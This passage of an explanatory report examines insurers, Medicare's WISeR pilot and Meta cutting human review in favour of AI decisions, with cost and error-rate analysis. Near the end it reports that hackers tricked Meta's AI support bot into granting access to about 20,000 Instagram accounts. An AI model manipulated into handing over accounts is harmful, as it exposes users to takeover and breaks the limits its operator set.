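How staff were paid and disciplined would help explain why review was thorough or careless. UnitedHealth agreed to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. It resisted producing the performance measures for coordinators, arguing that coordinators can't deny care. But coordinators decide which cases physicians see. If a coordinator's rating depended on keeping stays close to the forecast, the coordinator would be safer referring a doubtful case to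 a physician than approving more days. A physician with too little time might then deny it, even if no one had told either of them to follow the software.

### Cigna's faster system

Cigna, another large insurer, is fighting a separate lawsuit over a system called PxDx. According to Potter, the plaintiffs allege that PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna disputes this. It has said that the software checks routine procedures against diagnosis codes to speed up payment, and that the check doesn't stop anyone from getting care because it takes place after treatment.

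Nobody can read a medical record in a second, so if the allegation against Cigna is correct, its doctors were not reviewing individual patients. Many of the denials could still have been right. If a billing rule covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a longer review would not change the result. That defence would not work for a patient in a nursing facility, because whether someone can safely go home depends on details that no code records. A wrong denial by UnitedHealth could also end a patient's treatment, whereas one by Cigna would leave the patient with a bill.

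### The lawsuit so far

The plaintiffs sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws they relied on. He let two claims continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. He later limited the contract claims to the terms of the Evidence of Coverage.

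This makes the case narrower than much of the publicity suggests. The court is deciding whether clinical staff and physicians made the coverage decisions, as UnitedHealth had told its members they would. It is not deciding whether nH Predict is accurate or whether Lokken needed more therapy. Whether UnitedHealth wins could therefore depend on whether its physicians ignored the tool, regardless of how accurate its forecasts were.

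The parties then fought over documents. In March 2026, in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over much of what the plaintiffs wanted, including:

- its policies for nursing facility claims since January 2017, more than two years before it began using nH Predict;
- documents on the software's purpose and on whether naviHealth designed it to replace physicians' decisions;
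- any savings on care after hospital stays that UnitedHealth projected when it bought naviHealth;
- records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors;
- the work of its internal AI Review Board on nH Predict.

The list covers much of what an outsider would need to tell real review from nominal review and to connect any difference to cost. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who issued the order, did not say which side was right and left the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions for later. She mentioned the Senate staff's finding that denials had more than doubled only to explain why older documents were relevant.

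Elkins refused to order UnitedHealth to produce the software's source code, its data or the medical guidelines behind it, so the plaintiffs will find it hard to test the forecasts themselves. She also excluded policies for rehabilitation hospitals, because the plaintiffs had no evidence that UnitedHealth used nH Predict there. That is reasonable in a contract case, but those policies would have helped show whether the software or a general policy change caused the rise in denials. UnitedHealth asked for more time, and the judge moved the deadline from March 30 to April 29, as Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*.

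The latest dispute is over damages. The plaintiffs want "price premium" damages, the difference between what members paid for plans that promised decisions by clinicians and what the plans were worth if software made the decisions. This approach doesn't require them to prove that each patient should have had more care, but the sums could be small compared with the harm. Kell paid $130 a month for her plan and says she spent about $10,000 on care after UnitedHealth stopped paying. A refund of a full year's premiums would cover less than a sixth of that. As an alternative, the plaintiffs seek compensation for losses caused by the alleged breaches.

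UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine as a defence against the plaintiffs' damages theory. The doctrine generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator, and Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to the federal Medicare agency that help determine premiums. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) objects that UnitedHealth knew about the damages theory for more than two years before raising this defence. It also cites a Minnesota case in which the doctrine did not protect an insurer that had never disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator.

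On September 1, 2026, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). She did not rule on whether it would succeed. A successful defence could defeat the price-premium claim even if the plaintiffs prove that software made the decisions.

The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent other members as a class. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of May 21 schedules arguments on that question into the spring of 2027 and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. In September, Elkins gave the plaintiffs' experts until October 14 and asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps, so the trial may slip further. Documents that the two sides exchange before trial don't automatically become public, so the public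 may not learn how many minutes UnitedHealth's physicians spent on each case until somebody uses those figures in a motion or in court.

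## Medicare's WISeR pilot, which pays vendors from savings

UnitedHealth promised members that clinicians would make coverage decisions, but the public can't see what its staff gained or lost by refusing care. A newer federal programme has published rules for both clinician review and payment, so outsiders can estimate the strength of the safeguard and of the incentive to skimp on it. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), a pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington that may run until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments, and they earn a fee when they refuse one. A clinician must confirm each refusal.

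The pilot covers traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly and had rarely required doctors to get approval first. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, lists the 13 services in the pilot, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, cement for collapsed bones in the spine, neck fusion, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. CMS considers these services prone to fraud or overuse, and it has some reason to. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026).

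### From request to decision

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes how a vendor handles a request:

1. The doctor sends the patient's records to the vendor, either directly or through the contractor that processes Medicare claims in the region.
2. The vendor dismisses requests that lack essential details, duplicate another request or fall outside the pilot. It doesn't consider whether those patients need the treatment.
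3. Software and clinicians compare the remaining requests with Medicare's coverage rules.
4. If a request meets the rules, the vendor approves it for 120 days. If it seems not to, a clinician must review it and confirm this before the vendor refuses.
5. The vendor replies within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit any number of times and ask to discuss the case with a clinician who knows the specialty. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway, but Medicare will then deny the claim and the doctor will have to appeal. If a doctor never asks for approval, Medicare holds the claim until the vendor reviews it.

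CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires an "appropriately licensed" clinician to review every refusal. Neither document sets a minimum time for the review, so a quick signature could satisfy the rule, as it could at UnitedHealth. The requirement doesn't cover dismissals, so software could issue them alone, but vendors earn nothing from dismissals and have no direct reason to overuse them.

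### What a refusal earns

A vendor also earns nothing for approving a request. For a refusal that stands, CMS pays

fee = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently spent when a patient in that state had the treatment. The discount is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so vendors don't profit from savings that predate them. The quality multiplier depends on a score that reflects accuracy and timeliness. The multiplier is 100% for a score of at least 85, 95% for 60 to 84, and 90% for anything lower.

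Other rules reduce the gain from a wrongful refusal. The vendor gets no fee if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and wins, and CMS takes the fee back if a later appeal succeeds. The vendor can earn only one fee for the same patient and treatment, but it must pay to process every resubmission. CMS argues that this gives vendors a reason to get the first decision right.

Like an insurer, a vendor can profit from some of the errors it misses. It loses a possible fee whenever it mistakenly approves a request, but loses the fee for a mistaken refusal only if somebody contests it. Vendors therefore have more reason to pay clinicians to look for grounds to refuse than for grounds to approve.

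An exemption for reliable doctors may add to the problem, because the vendor can't earn fees from exempt doctors and its decisions help determine who qualifies. Since July 2026, doctors have been able to skip the process if they have made at least ten requests and the vendor has approved at least 90% of them. The vendor may lower the 90% threshold but not raise it.

### Ten more minutes of a clinician's time

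An example shows how large a penalty would have to be to make careful review profitable. Suppose Medicare spends $1,000 on an injection and denied 5% of such claims in 2025. A vendor with a full quality score then earns $237.50 for each refusal that stands. If a clinician costs $150 an hour, ten more minutes of review cost $25.

Suppose the vendor is about to refuse 100 requests after a quick review, but ten of them meet Medicare's rules. Spending ten more minutes on each request would reveal all ten mistakes. Without the extra time, five of the ten doctors resubmit and win, and the other five give up. Each resubmission costs the vendor $50 to process. The second column repeats the calculation for a $20,000 implant.

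| 100 doubtful refusals | $1,000 injection | $20,000 implant |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for each refusal that stands | $237.50 | $4,750 |
| Cost of ten more minutes on each | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Fees lost by approving the five that would have stood | $1,188 | $23,750 |
| Saving on resubmissions | $250 | $250 |
| Net cost of careful review | $3,438 | $26,000 |
| Penalty needed per wrong refusal, if CMS audits all refusals | $344 | $2,600 |
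| Penalty needed per wrong refusal, if CMS audits 5% | $6,875 | $52,000 |
| Loss of fees if the quality multiplier falls to 90% | $2,256 | $45,125 |

Without penalties, the vendor earns more by refusing quickly in both cases. To remove that advantage for injections, CMS would need to charge the vendor $6,875 for each wrong refusal it found, about 29 times the fee, if it audited one refusal in 20. Resubmissions don't change the result much. Even if all ten doctors resubmitted and won, careful review of the injections would cost $2,500 and save only $500.

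The quality multiplier looks strong enough for the implants but not for the injections. It would have more effect on a vendor that also issued many clear-cut refusals, because a low score cuts all of the vendor's fees for the quarter. But 90 of the 100 quick refusals in the example were correct, so if the score measured only that share, the vendor would score 90, stay in the top band and lose no fees.

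CMS has stronger sanctions. It can demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove a vendor from the pilot, and losing several years of fees would outweigh any saving on clinicians. The deterrent therefore depends mostly on whether vendors expect CMS to find and act on wrongful refusals. CMS says it will audit vendors regularly. Representative DelBene and other House Democrats asked in a June 22 letter when it would publish the first audit (DelBene's office, 2026).

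### Results by state

The same letter said CMS had not released comprehensive data, and asked for the numbers of refusals, appeals and reversals in each state. Much of the public information comes from hospitals, journalists and a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Records EFF obtained show that two vendors refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months. At the rates in the example, ten more minutes on each refusal would have cost about $500,000, and the vendors' fees would have been $4.75 million if every refusal had been for an injection and none had been overturned. The vendors could probably have afforded careful review, but the records don't show how long their clinicians spent on reviews.

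Courthouse News names the six vendors. Each has one state, and accounts of the other five leave Texas to Cohere Health.

| State | Vendor | Reported result in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | CMS learned in February that Zyter had sent no decision letters | Hanson |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaited a decision letter on February 6, some for 23 days | Hanson |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | The online portal, due on January 5, was still not working on February 5 | Hanson |
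| Oklahoma | Humata Health | A radiologist reported waiting six to eight weeks for payment | KFF Health News |
| Texas | Cohere Health | 62% of requests approved at first, rising to 84% | AASM |
| Washington | Virtix Health | More refusals than approvals in the first three months | EFF |

The entries for Arizona, New Jersey and Ohio come from CMS's letters to the vendors, as reported in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The Texas figures come from a Washington Post analysis that the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) cites from EFF's complaint.

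The refusal rates in Texas and Washington are higher than those of private Medicare Advantage plans, which refused 12% of standard requests in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. But CMS picked services it thought doctors overused, so a higher rate doesn't by itself mean the vendors were wrong. Abe Sutton, director of the CMS centre running the pilot, told the Washington Post that the agency expected some early differences from Medicare Advantage, as PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports. Brian Covino, chief medical officer of Cohere Health, the Texas vendor, expected approvals to rise as doctors learned what paperwork to send.

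AASM attributes the rise in Texas to human review, which could mean two things. If software approved 62% of requests and clinicians then approved another 22%, the clinicians approved more than half of the cases the software passed to them, which would be good evidence of real review. But if the vendor formally refused 38% and approved the 22% only after doctors resubmitted, it reversed more than half of its refusals, which would suggest that the first review was poor or that the first requests lacked documents.

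CMS told members of Congress that early reports showed vendors deciding within about three days, but the University of Washington's hospitals reported average waits of 15 to 20 days. According to Senator Maria Cantwell's office, procedures in the state that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks. The Washington figures come from hospitals that would benefit from fewer refusals and less paperwork, and RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays* notes that they cover only three hospital systems. But CMS's letter to Genzeon confirms that long waits occurred elsewhere, and EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days.

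Part of the disagreement may come from each side measuring the wait to a different endpoint. House Democrats suspect that CMS counts the time until the vendor decides, rather than until the doctor receives the tracking number needed to bill Medicare. According to CMS's guide, generating that number can take 24 to 36 hours, which is too little to explain a two-week gap.

Delay can harm patients even when the payment rule works as CMS intended. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old in Washington, applied for an injection for severe back pain. Virtix refused it on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after he applied. In the meantime he couldn't drive or leave the house. Virtix should earn no fee for a refusal it reversed, but it also owes no penalty for the delay.

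### Fewer treatments

The pilot has reduced the use of the services it targets. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that use of untargeted services did not change significantly, so a general fall in care is unlikely to explain the result.

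Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The gap was largest in the first three months and then narrowed. A backlog that postponed some treatments could explain this, although doctors may also have become better at getting approval. Some doctors may have stopped requesting treatments they expected the vendor to refuse, and vendors earn nothing from requests that are never made. The fall in treatment therefore may not measure how many people vendors refused.

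### Whether software refused care on its own

Some doctors suspect that AI made up details in the refusals they received. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the refusal cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and got a refusal about the middle of the back.

The vendors say humans make the final decisions, and Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, said he hadn't heard of any such AI errors. He also said Humata's system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. That figure covers only automatic approvals, which the rules allow, so it doesn't show who makes the refusals.

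None of these accounts shows that software refused anyone without a clinician's involvement. Webb's refusal could have come from a clinician who misread the file, from one who signed a faulty AI summary without checking it, or from software alone. Signing without checking would be nominal review, which would comply with the rule on paper. Time stamps and independent second reviews, which would help settle the UnitedHealth case, could also distinguish these possibilities.

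The clearest evidence of decisions made without review involves approvals. According to EFF, Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every Ohio request until the software was ready. The company had no time for full testing, and CMS had declined to delay the start. Requiring a clinician only for refusals helped patients here, because a vendor that wasn't ready to review requests could still approve them.

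### CMS's response

CMS intervened early, sending letters to four of the six vendors between January and March to demand information or corrections. In Hanson's account, most of the complaints concern vendors' late letters and missing systems, which CMS can detect without rereading a patient's file. CMS questioned the refusals themselves only in its letter to Virtix, citing "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the pilot's guidance. CMS also threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments if it missed its deadlines, a much heavier sanction than a 10% cut.

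Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter said it had joined about a month after the others and that its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. A rushed launch could plausibly explain the unsent letters and broken portals, since vendors earn nothing from them. It explains unjustified refusals less well, but the published letters contain no evidence that a vendor cut review time to earn more fees.

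In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill containing the ban stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026.

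## Meta's replacement of human content reviewers

Medicare's pilot requires a clinician to confirm each refusal, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is mostly free to decide whether a person looks at a post before it comes down. Meta is also both developer and deployer for much of this work, because it builds moderation software and runs it on its own platforms. The case can therefore show whether a company keeps the human review it promised when it also has to pay for it, but not whether a deployer drops safeguards that a separate developer assumed.

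Meta briefly relied on another developer's model for part of the work. It used Google's Gemini for moderation before telling staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

### How a post passes through moderation

Moderation on a large platform usually works like this:

1. Software scans a post and estimates how likely it is to break a rule. It removes clear violations and leaves clearly harmless posts alone, so the platform can handle far more posts than any workforce could read.
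2. Doubtful posts, and many that users report, go to a human reviewer, who can judge context, such as whether a threat is a joke or a violent video is news footage.
3. The platform tells the user what it decided, and the user can appeal. A second look can restore a post and reveal where first decisions go wrong.
4. Staff recheck a sample of decisions to estimate how often the whole system makes mistakes.

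Meta has paid outside firms such as Accenture to supply reviewers for the second step, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the company allows appeals unless there are extreme safety concerns, and that it also restores posts when it finds a mistake itself.

Meta is now giving much of the second step to large language models. Suppose software examines 10,000 posts, settles 9,900 and sends 100 to human reviewers. If a language model takes over half of those 100, people still review 50, and if it takes over 90%, they review ten. The 100 posts are only 1% of the total, but they were the hardest for the older software.

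### Automating product-risk reviews

Before Meta launched a new feature, its staff also used to assess whether the feature might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) describes internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

Risk assessors previously had to approve a feature before it could reach users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision listing the risks and how to address them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. A person may still review a project if it raises new risks or the team wants more feedback, but human review is no longer the default.

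Product teams at Meta now largely decide whether their work gets human review, which slows their launches. NPR reports that Meta evaluates these teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

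Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human expertise for new and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions. But the documents show that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both could be true if Meta classes some changes in those areas as low-risk.

Later in 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk division. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff that after the move to automation "we don't need as many roles in some areas", according to Social Media Today. Meta evidently saved money on staff, although its stated aim had been to simplify decisions. NPR's documents date from the first weeks of the change, so they are too early to show whether riskier features passed review.

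### From freeing reviewers to replacing them

At first Meta presented AI moderation as a way to help its human reviewers. In May 2025 it said it was using language models to screen out posts that almost certainly broke no rules, which freed reviewers to focus on posts more likely to break them. By December, Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it expected to need less human review wherever the work was easy to automate. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would reduce its reliance on outside vendors over "the next few years".

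In the March announcement, Meta also committed to having people review some content and play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), AI will take the lead only where it has consistently performed better than the existing system in all of Meta's tests, and Meta will keep monitoring it afterwards.

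These commitments give Meta a lot of discretion. Meta promises that a person will decide appeals over lost accounts, but not appeals over removed posts. It also chooses the tests, sets the pass mark and defines which decisions count as high-risk.

In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of human review requests at Meta. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), AI was to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) applies the 90% figure to Meta's content decisions generally, which goes further than other accounts of the same report.

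Those accounts also differ on when Meta reached the halfway point. The Decoder puts it in 2025, while the Chinese report *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (凤凰网科技, 2026) puts it in 2026. If 2026 is right, Meta moved much faster than its March announcement suggested.

### Savings and other motives

The strongest evidence that cost was a motive comes from the Financial Times's sources. According to 凤凰网科技, four people familiar with the matter described an accelerated plan that could save Meta billions of dollars a year. The outlet calls the plan part of a wider effort to lower operating costs. heise online reports that informants saw it mainly as a way to help pay for Meta's very large investments in AI. Meta denies this and says the purpose is better moderation.

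In spring 2026, Meta eliminated about 8,000 jobs, 10% of its workforce, and reassigned another 7,000 employees while spending billions on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* notes that the cuts included people on integrity teams, which deal with harmful content and abuse.

Executives had considered going further with Project OT, a plan for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, according to the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). In planning exercises, they explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Meta told Reuters that this figure concerned particular units and that the scenarios included transfers as well as layoffs, according to InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників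 Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026).

Zuckerberg called off a second wave of cuts hours before the first began in May. By then employees were in revolt, and internal data suggested that AI agents weren't delivering the productivity Meta had hoped for. InternetUA reports that major technical incidents and possible data leaks had risen by 40%. These were in Meta's internal systems rather than in moderation, but they gave its leaders a reason to be cautious about replacing people quickly.

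Some of Meta's other reasons are good. It says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. The systems can also spare people from looking at graphic material all day. And Meta had favourable test results before its leaders drew up Project OT in January 2026. Meta's December 2025 report found that a language model was better than both human reviewers and older software at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities.

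Better quality doesn't explain why Meta needs fewer reviewers. Meta is letting some vendors' contracts lapse, when it could have kept their staff and given them more time on difficult posts, much as it said it was doing in 2025. It probably wanted both better moderation and lower costs, and the savings may have determined how fast it moved.

In terms of the simple model, Meta also bears only a small share of the harm from missed errors. Users can lose a post or their customer base, or see a video of someone being killed, but these errors cost Meta money only if users leave, advertisers object or a regulator fines it.

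### What "13% fewer mistakes" means

Saving money would be compatible with good moderation if the AI were better than the people it replaced, and Meta says it is. In a statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), the company says its latest tests show that on average the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content and find 10% more actual violations.

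Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, of which 900 break the rules and 100 don't. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the AI would remove 990 posts that break the rules and 87 that don't.

But an average can improve while many users get worse decisions. In this invented example, English accounts for most of the human reviewers' mistakes:

| Language of post | Mistakes by human reviewers | Mistakes by AI | Change |
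|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 600 | −25% |
| All others | 200 | 270 | +35% |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

Meta could truthfully report 13% fewer mistakes even if the AI were much worse for everyone who doesn't write in English. Its statement doesn't break the figure down by language, so it doesn't rule this out.

The same applies to types of content. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, Meta found that AI caught twice as many violations as its review teams and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. If the 13% average includes any gains that large, the AI must do less well on other types of content, and it may do worse than people on some of them.

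It also matters which humans the AI outperformed. Meta says it compares the AI's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". Those reviewers' decisions probably serve as the correct answers, since the AI could hardly make fewer mistakes than the people whose judgement defines a mistake. The humans it outperformed would then be ordinary reviewers. If Meta's vendors gave them too little time per post, earlier cost-cutting had already lowered the standard the AI beat. Users would still be better off than before, but perhaps worse off than if reviewers had enough time.

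A reviewer working with the AI might do better than either alone. But reviewers may defer to the AI's answer, as many radiologists did in the mammogram experiment, so Meta would have to test the combination too.

Even a genuine 13% improvement would disappear from the total number of mistakes if cheaper decisions led Meta to make 15% more of them.

The models also depend on the people they are replacing. Meta trained the models on reviewers' past decisions, including decisions in appeals. With fewer reviewers, Meta will have fewer fresh examples of new slang and disputed cases, and fewer people who can tell whether the AI handled such cases correctly.

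Keeping enough people to measure how often the AI wrongly removes posts in each language would cost very little compared with savings of billions of dollars. If about 10% of removals in a language are wrong, Meta would need a random sample of roughly 3,500 removed posts in that language to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence. If three reviewers each spent a minute on every post, covering 50 languages would take 8,750 hours, or about 18 people working full-time for three months.

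The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, a body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked for something similar soon after the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. They thought the change could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in neglected languages, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

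### Meta's published error rates

Meta's regular reports give some evidence of how well its moderation has performed. Since the third quarter of 2025, they have included precision, the share of removals that were correct. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision rose from more than 87% in that quarter to around 92% by mid-2026 on Instagram, and from more than 90% to around 91% on Facebook.

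According to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Meta wrongly removed about 16.2 million pieces of content on Instagram and 36.5 million on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025. If total removals on Instagram stayed the same, a rise in precision to 92% would reduce wrongful removals there to about 10 million a quarter.

But a platform can also raise its precision by removing only the most blatant violations. Meta moved in this direction in January 2025, when it loosened its rules and focused its automated searches on severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) recorded that it then took action on less content in many areas and that users appealed less. By August, its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) recorded more than 75% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States.

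SMEX argues that the figures improved partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that violent content, bullying and harassment rose on Facebook in early 2025. A fall in mistakes or appeals therefore doesn't by itself show that moderation got better.

Prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content, is a better guide to what moderation misses. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, views of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 10 or 11 in every 10,000 to 7 or 8. Meta credits language models with the improvement. Over the same period, views of violent and graphic content rose from 15 or 16 in every 10,000 to 20 or 21, and Instagram had a similar increase. Meta attributes this to real-world events, such as wars and attacks,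 which do produce violent footage. Weaker moderation would also raise prevalence. Separate figures for countries far from those events would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Meta has also changed how it measures prevalence. It said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, that its next reports would reflect the use of AI in the measurement. If the AI that measures violations misses the same posts as the AI that removes them, measured prevalence will be lower than actual prevalence. Human measurement isn't perfectly consistent either. Meta attributed some earlier increases to changes in reviewer training, which affected how people labelled the samples.

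Automated systems can also make a great many mistakes at once. Human reviewers make plenty of mistakes, but thousands of them are unlikely to start making the same one at the same time. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what the company called "a very brief period". The previous quarter's rate was about 570,000 wrongful removals a day across both platforms, so each day of doubled errors would add more than half a million.

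### What staff and users report

Meta employees gave the Guardian a much bleaker account in November 2026. They said that "skeleton teams" were trying to moderate the platforms and that AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English. The AI took down legitimate posts, and users found it harder to get mistakes fixed. One employee had tried to contact certain teams and found that they no longer existed.

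Accounts of the Guardian's article differ on the size of the cuts. Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) describes cuts by half or two-thirds. A team of 30 would have 20 or 15 people left by Dupré's account, and 15 or 10 by the other.

Employees can see failures that don't show up in averages, but they also deal disproportionately with cases that have gone wrong, and the unhappiest may be the most likely to speak to a reporter. But the Financial Times's sources had made similar complaints five months earlier, saying that Meta was moving too quickly, had too few ways to measure performance and was still blocking or hiding harmless posts. Meta rejects the criticism.

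An outside count points the same way but is hard to interpret. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The group counts only the cases it hears about, so publicity may have raised the number, and some of the takedowns may have been correct. The figures also don't separate decisions by AI from decisions by people.

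The most concrete harm came from customer support. Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. Meta had announced the support assistant's worldwide launch in March, alongside the moderation changes, and listed password resets among its tasks. People fall for such tricks too, but a trick that works on an AI can be repeated on thousands of accounts before anyone notices.

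### YouTube in 2020

YouTube also let software replace much of its human review, then reversed the decision. In March 2020 the pandemic kept many reviewers out of the office, so YouTube began to remove more videos without a person checking them first. Its transparency reports show what happened:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
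| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. If YouTube had tracked only the appeal rate, it would have missed the fall in accuracy.

YouTube had expected more mistakes. In areas such as child safety and violent extremism, it preferred removing some harmless videos to leaving more of the dangerous ones up. It also generally withheld strikes, the penalties that can lead to a channel's termination, when no person had reviewed the video. In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that YouTube was bringing back more human review. Removals fell to about 7.9 million in the third quarter.

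YouTube's software was much less capable than today's language models, and YouTube acted because of a pandemic rather than to cut costs, so its error rates are weak evidence about Meta's. YouTube's return to human review is more relevant. It was quick because YouTube still had trained reviewers. If Meta's new systems perform badly after its vendors have dismissed their staff, the vendors will have to hire and train people while the mistakes continue.

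### TikTok's cuts and the EU's rules

TikTok's job cuts are closer to Meta's. In October 2024 it cut just under 500 jobs in Malaysia, most of them in moderation, as it shifted towards AI. In 2025 it moved to replace a team of about 150 in Berlin, whose members went on strike, and put 439 trust and safety jobs in London at risk. Between the Malaysian and London announcements, the share of violating content that TikTok said it removed automatically rose from 80% to over 85%. That figure does not measure how accurate the software's decisions were.

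The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires more informative figures. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year how many people moderate content in each official EU language. They must also publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate for each language, and report how many complaints led them to reverse a decision.

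TikTok's first report under the law listed 6,125 people moderating EU content in September 2023. The Berlin team would have been about 2.4% of them, so a bitter dispute at one office may involve only a small part of the workforce. The loss could be much larger for German speakers, which is why the breakdown by language matters. A headcount can also hide a change in experience, because a platform that replaces its own staff with the same number of contractors reports no reduction.

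An error rate based only on successful complaints would leave out uncontested mistakes, as the appeal figures did for UnitedHealth.

The DSA guarantees human involvement only when someone complains, so AI can make every first decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to challenge a decision free of charge, whether the platform removed their post or refused to remove one they had reported. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not make it "solely on the basis of automated means".

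Having people review only the removals that users appeal lets a platform keep most of the savings from automation. If reviewers needed one minute for a first decision and five for an appeal, checking all 11.4 million videos YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020 would have taken about 400 full-time reviewers. Handling the 325,000 appeals would have taken 56, but users who didn't appeal would have had no human review.

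Even complaints may get only nominal review, because the DSA, like the rules of Medicare's pilot, sets no minimum review time. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent body. Its decisions don't bind the platform, but a platform that loses must pay the body's fees, which gives platforms some financial reason to handle complaints properly.

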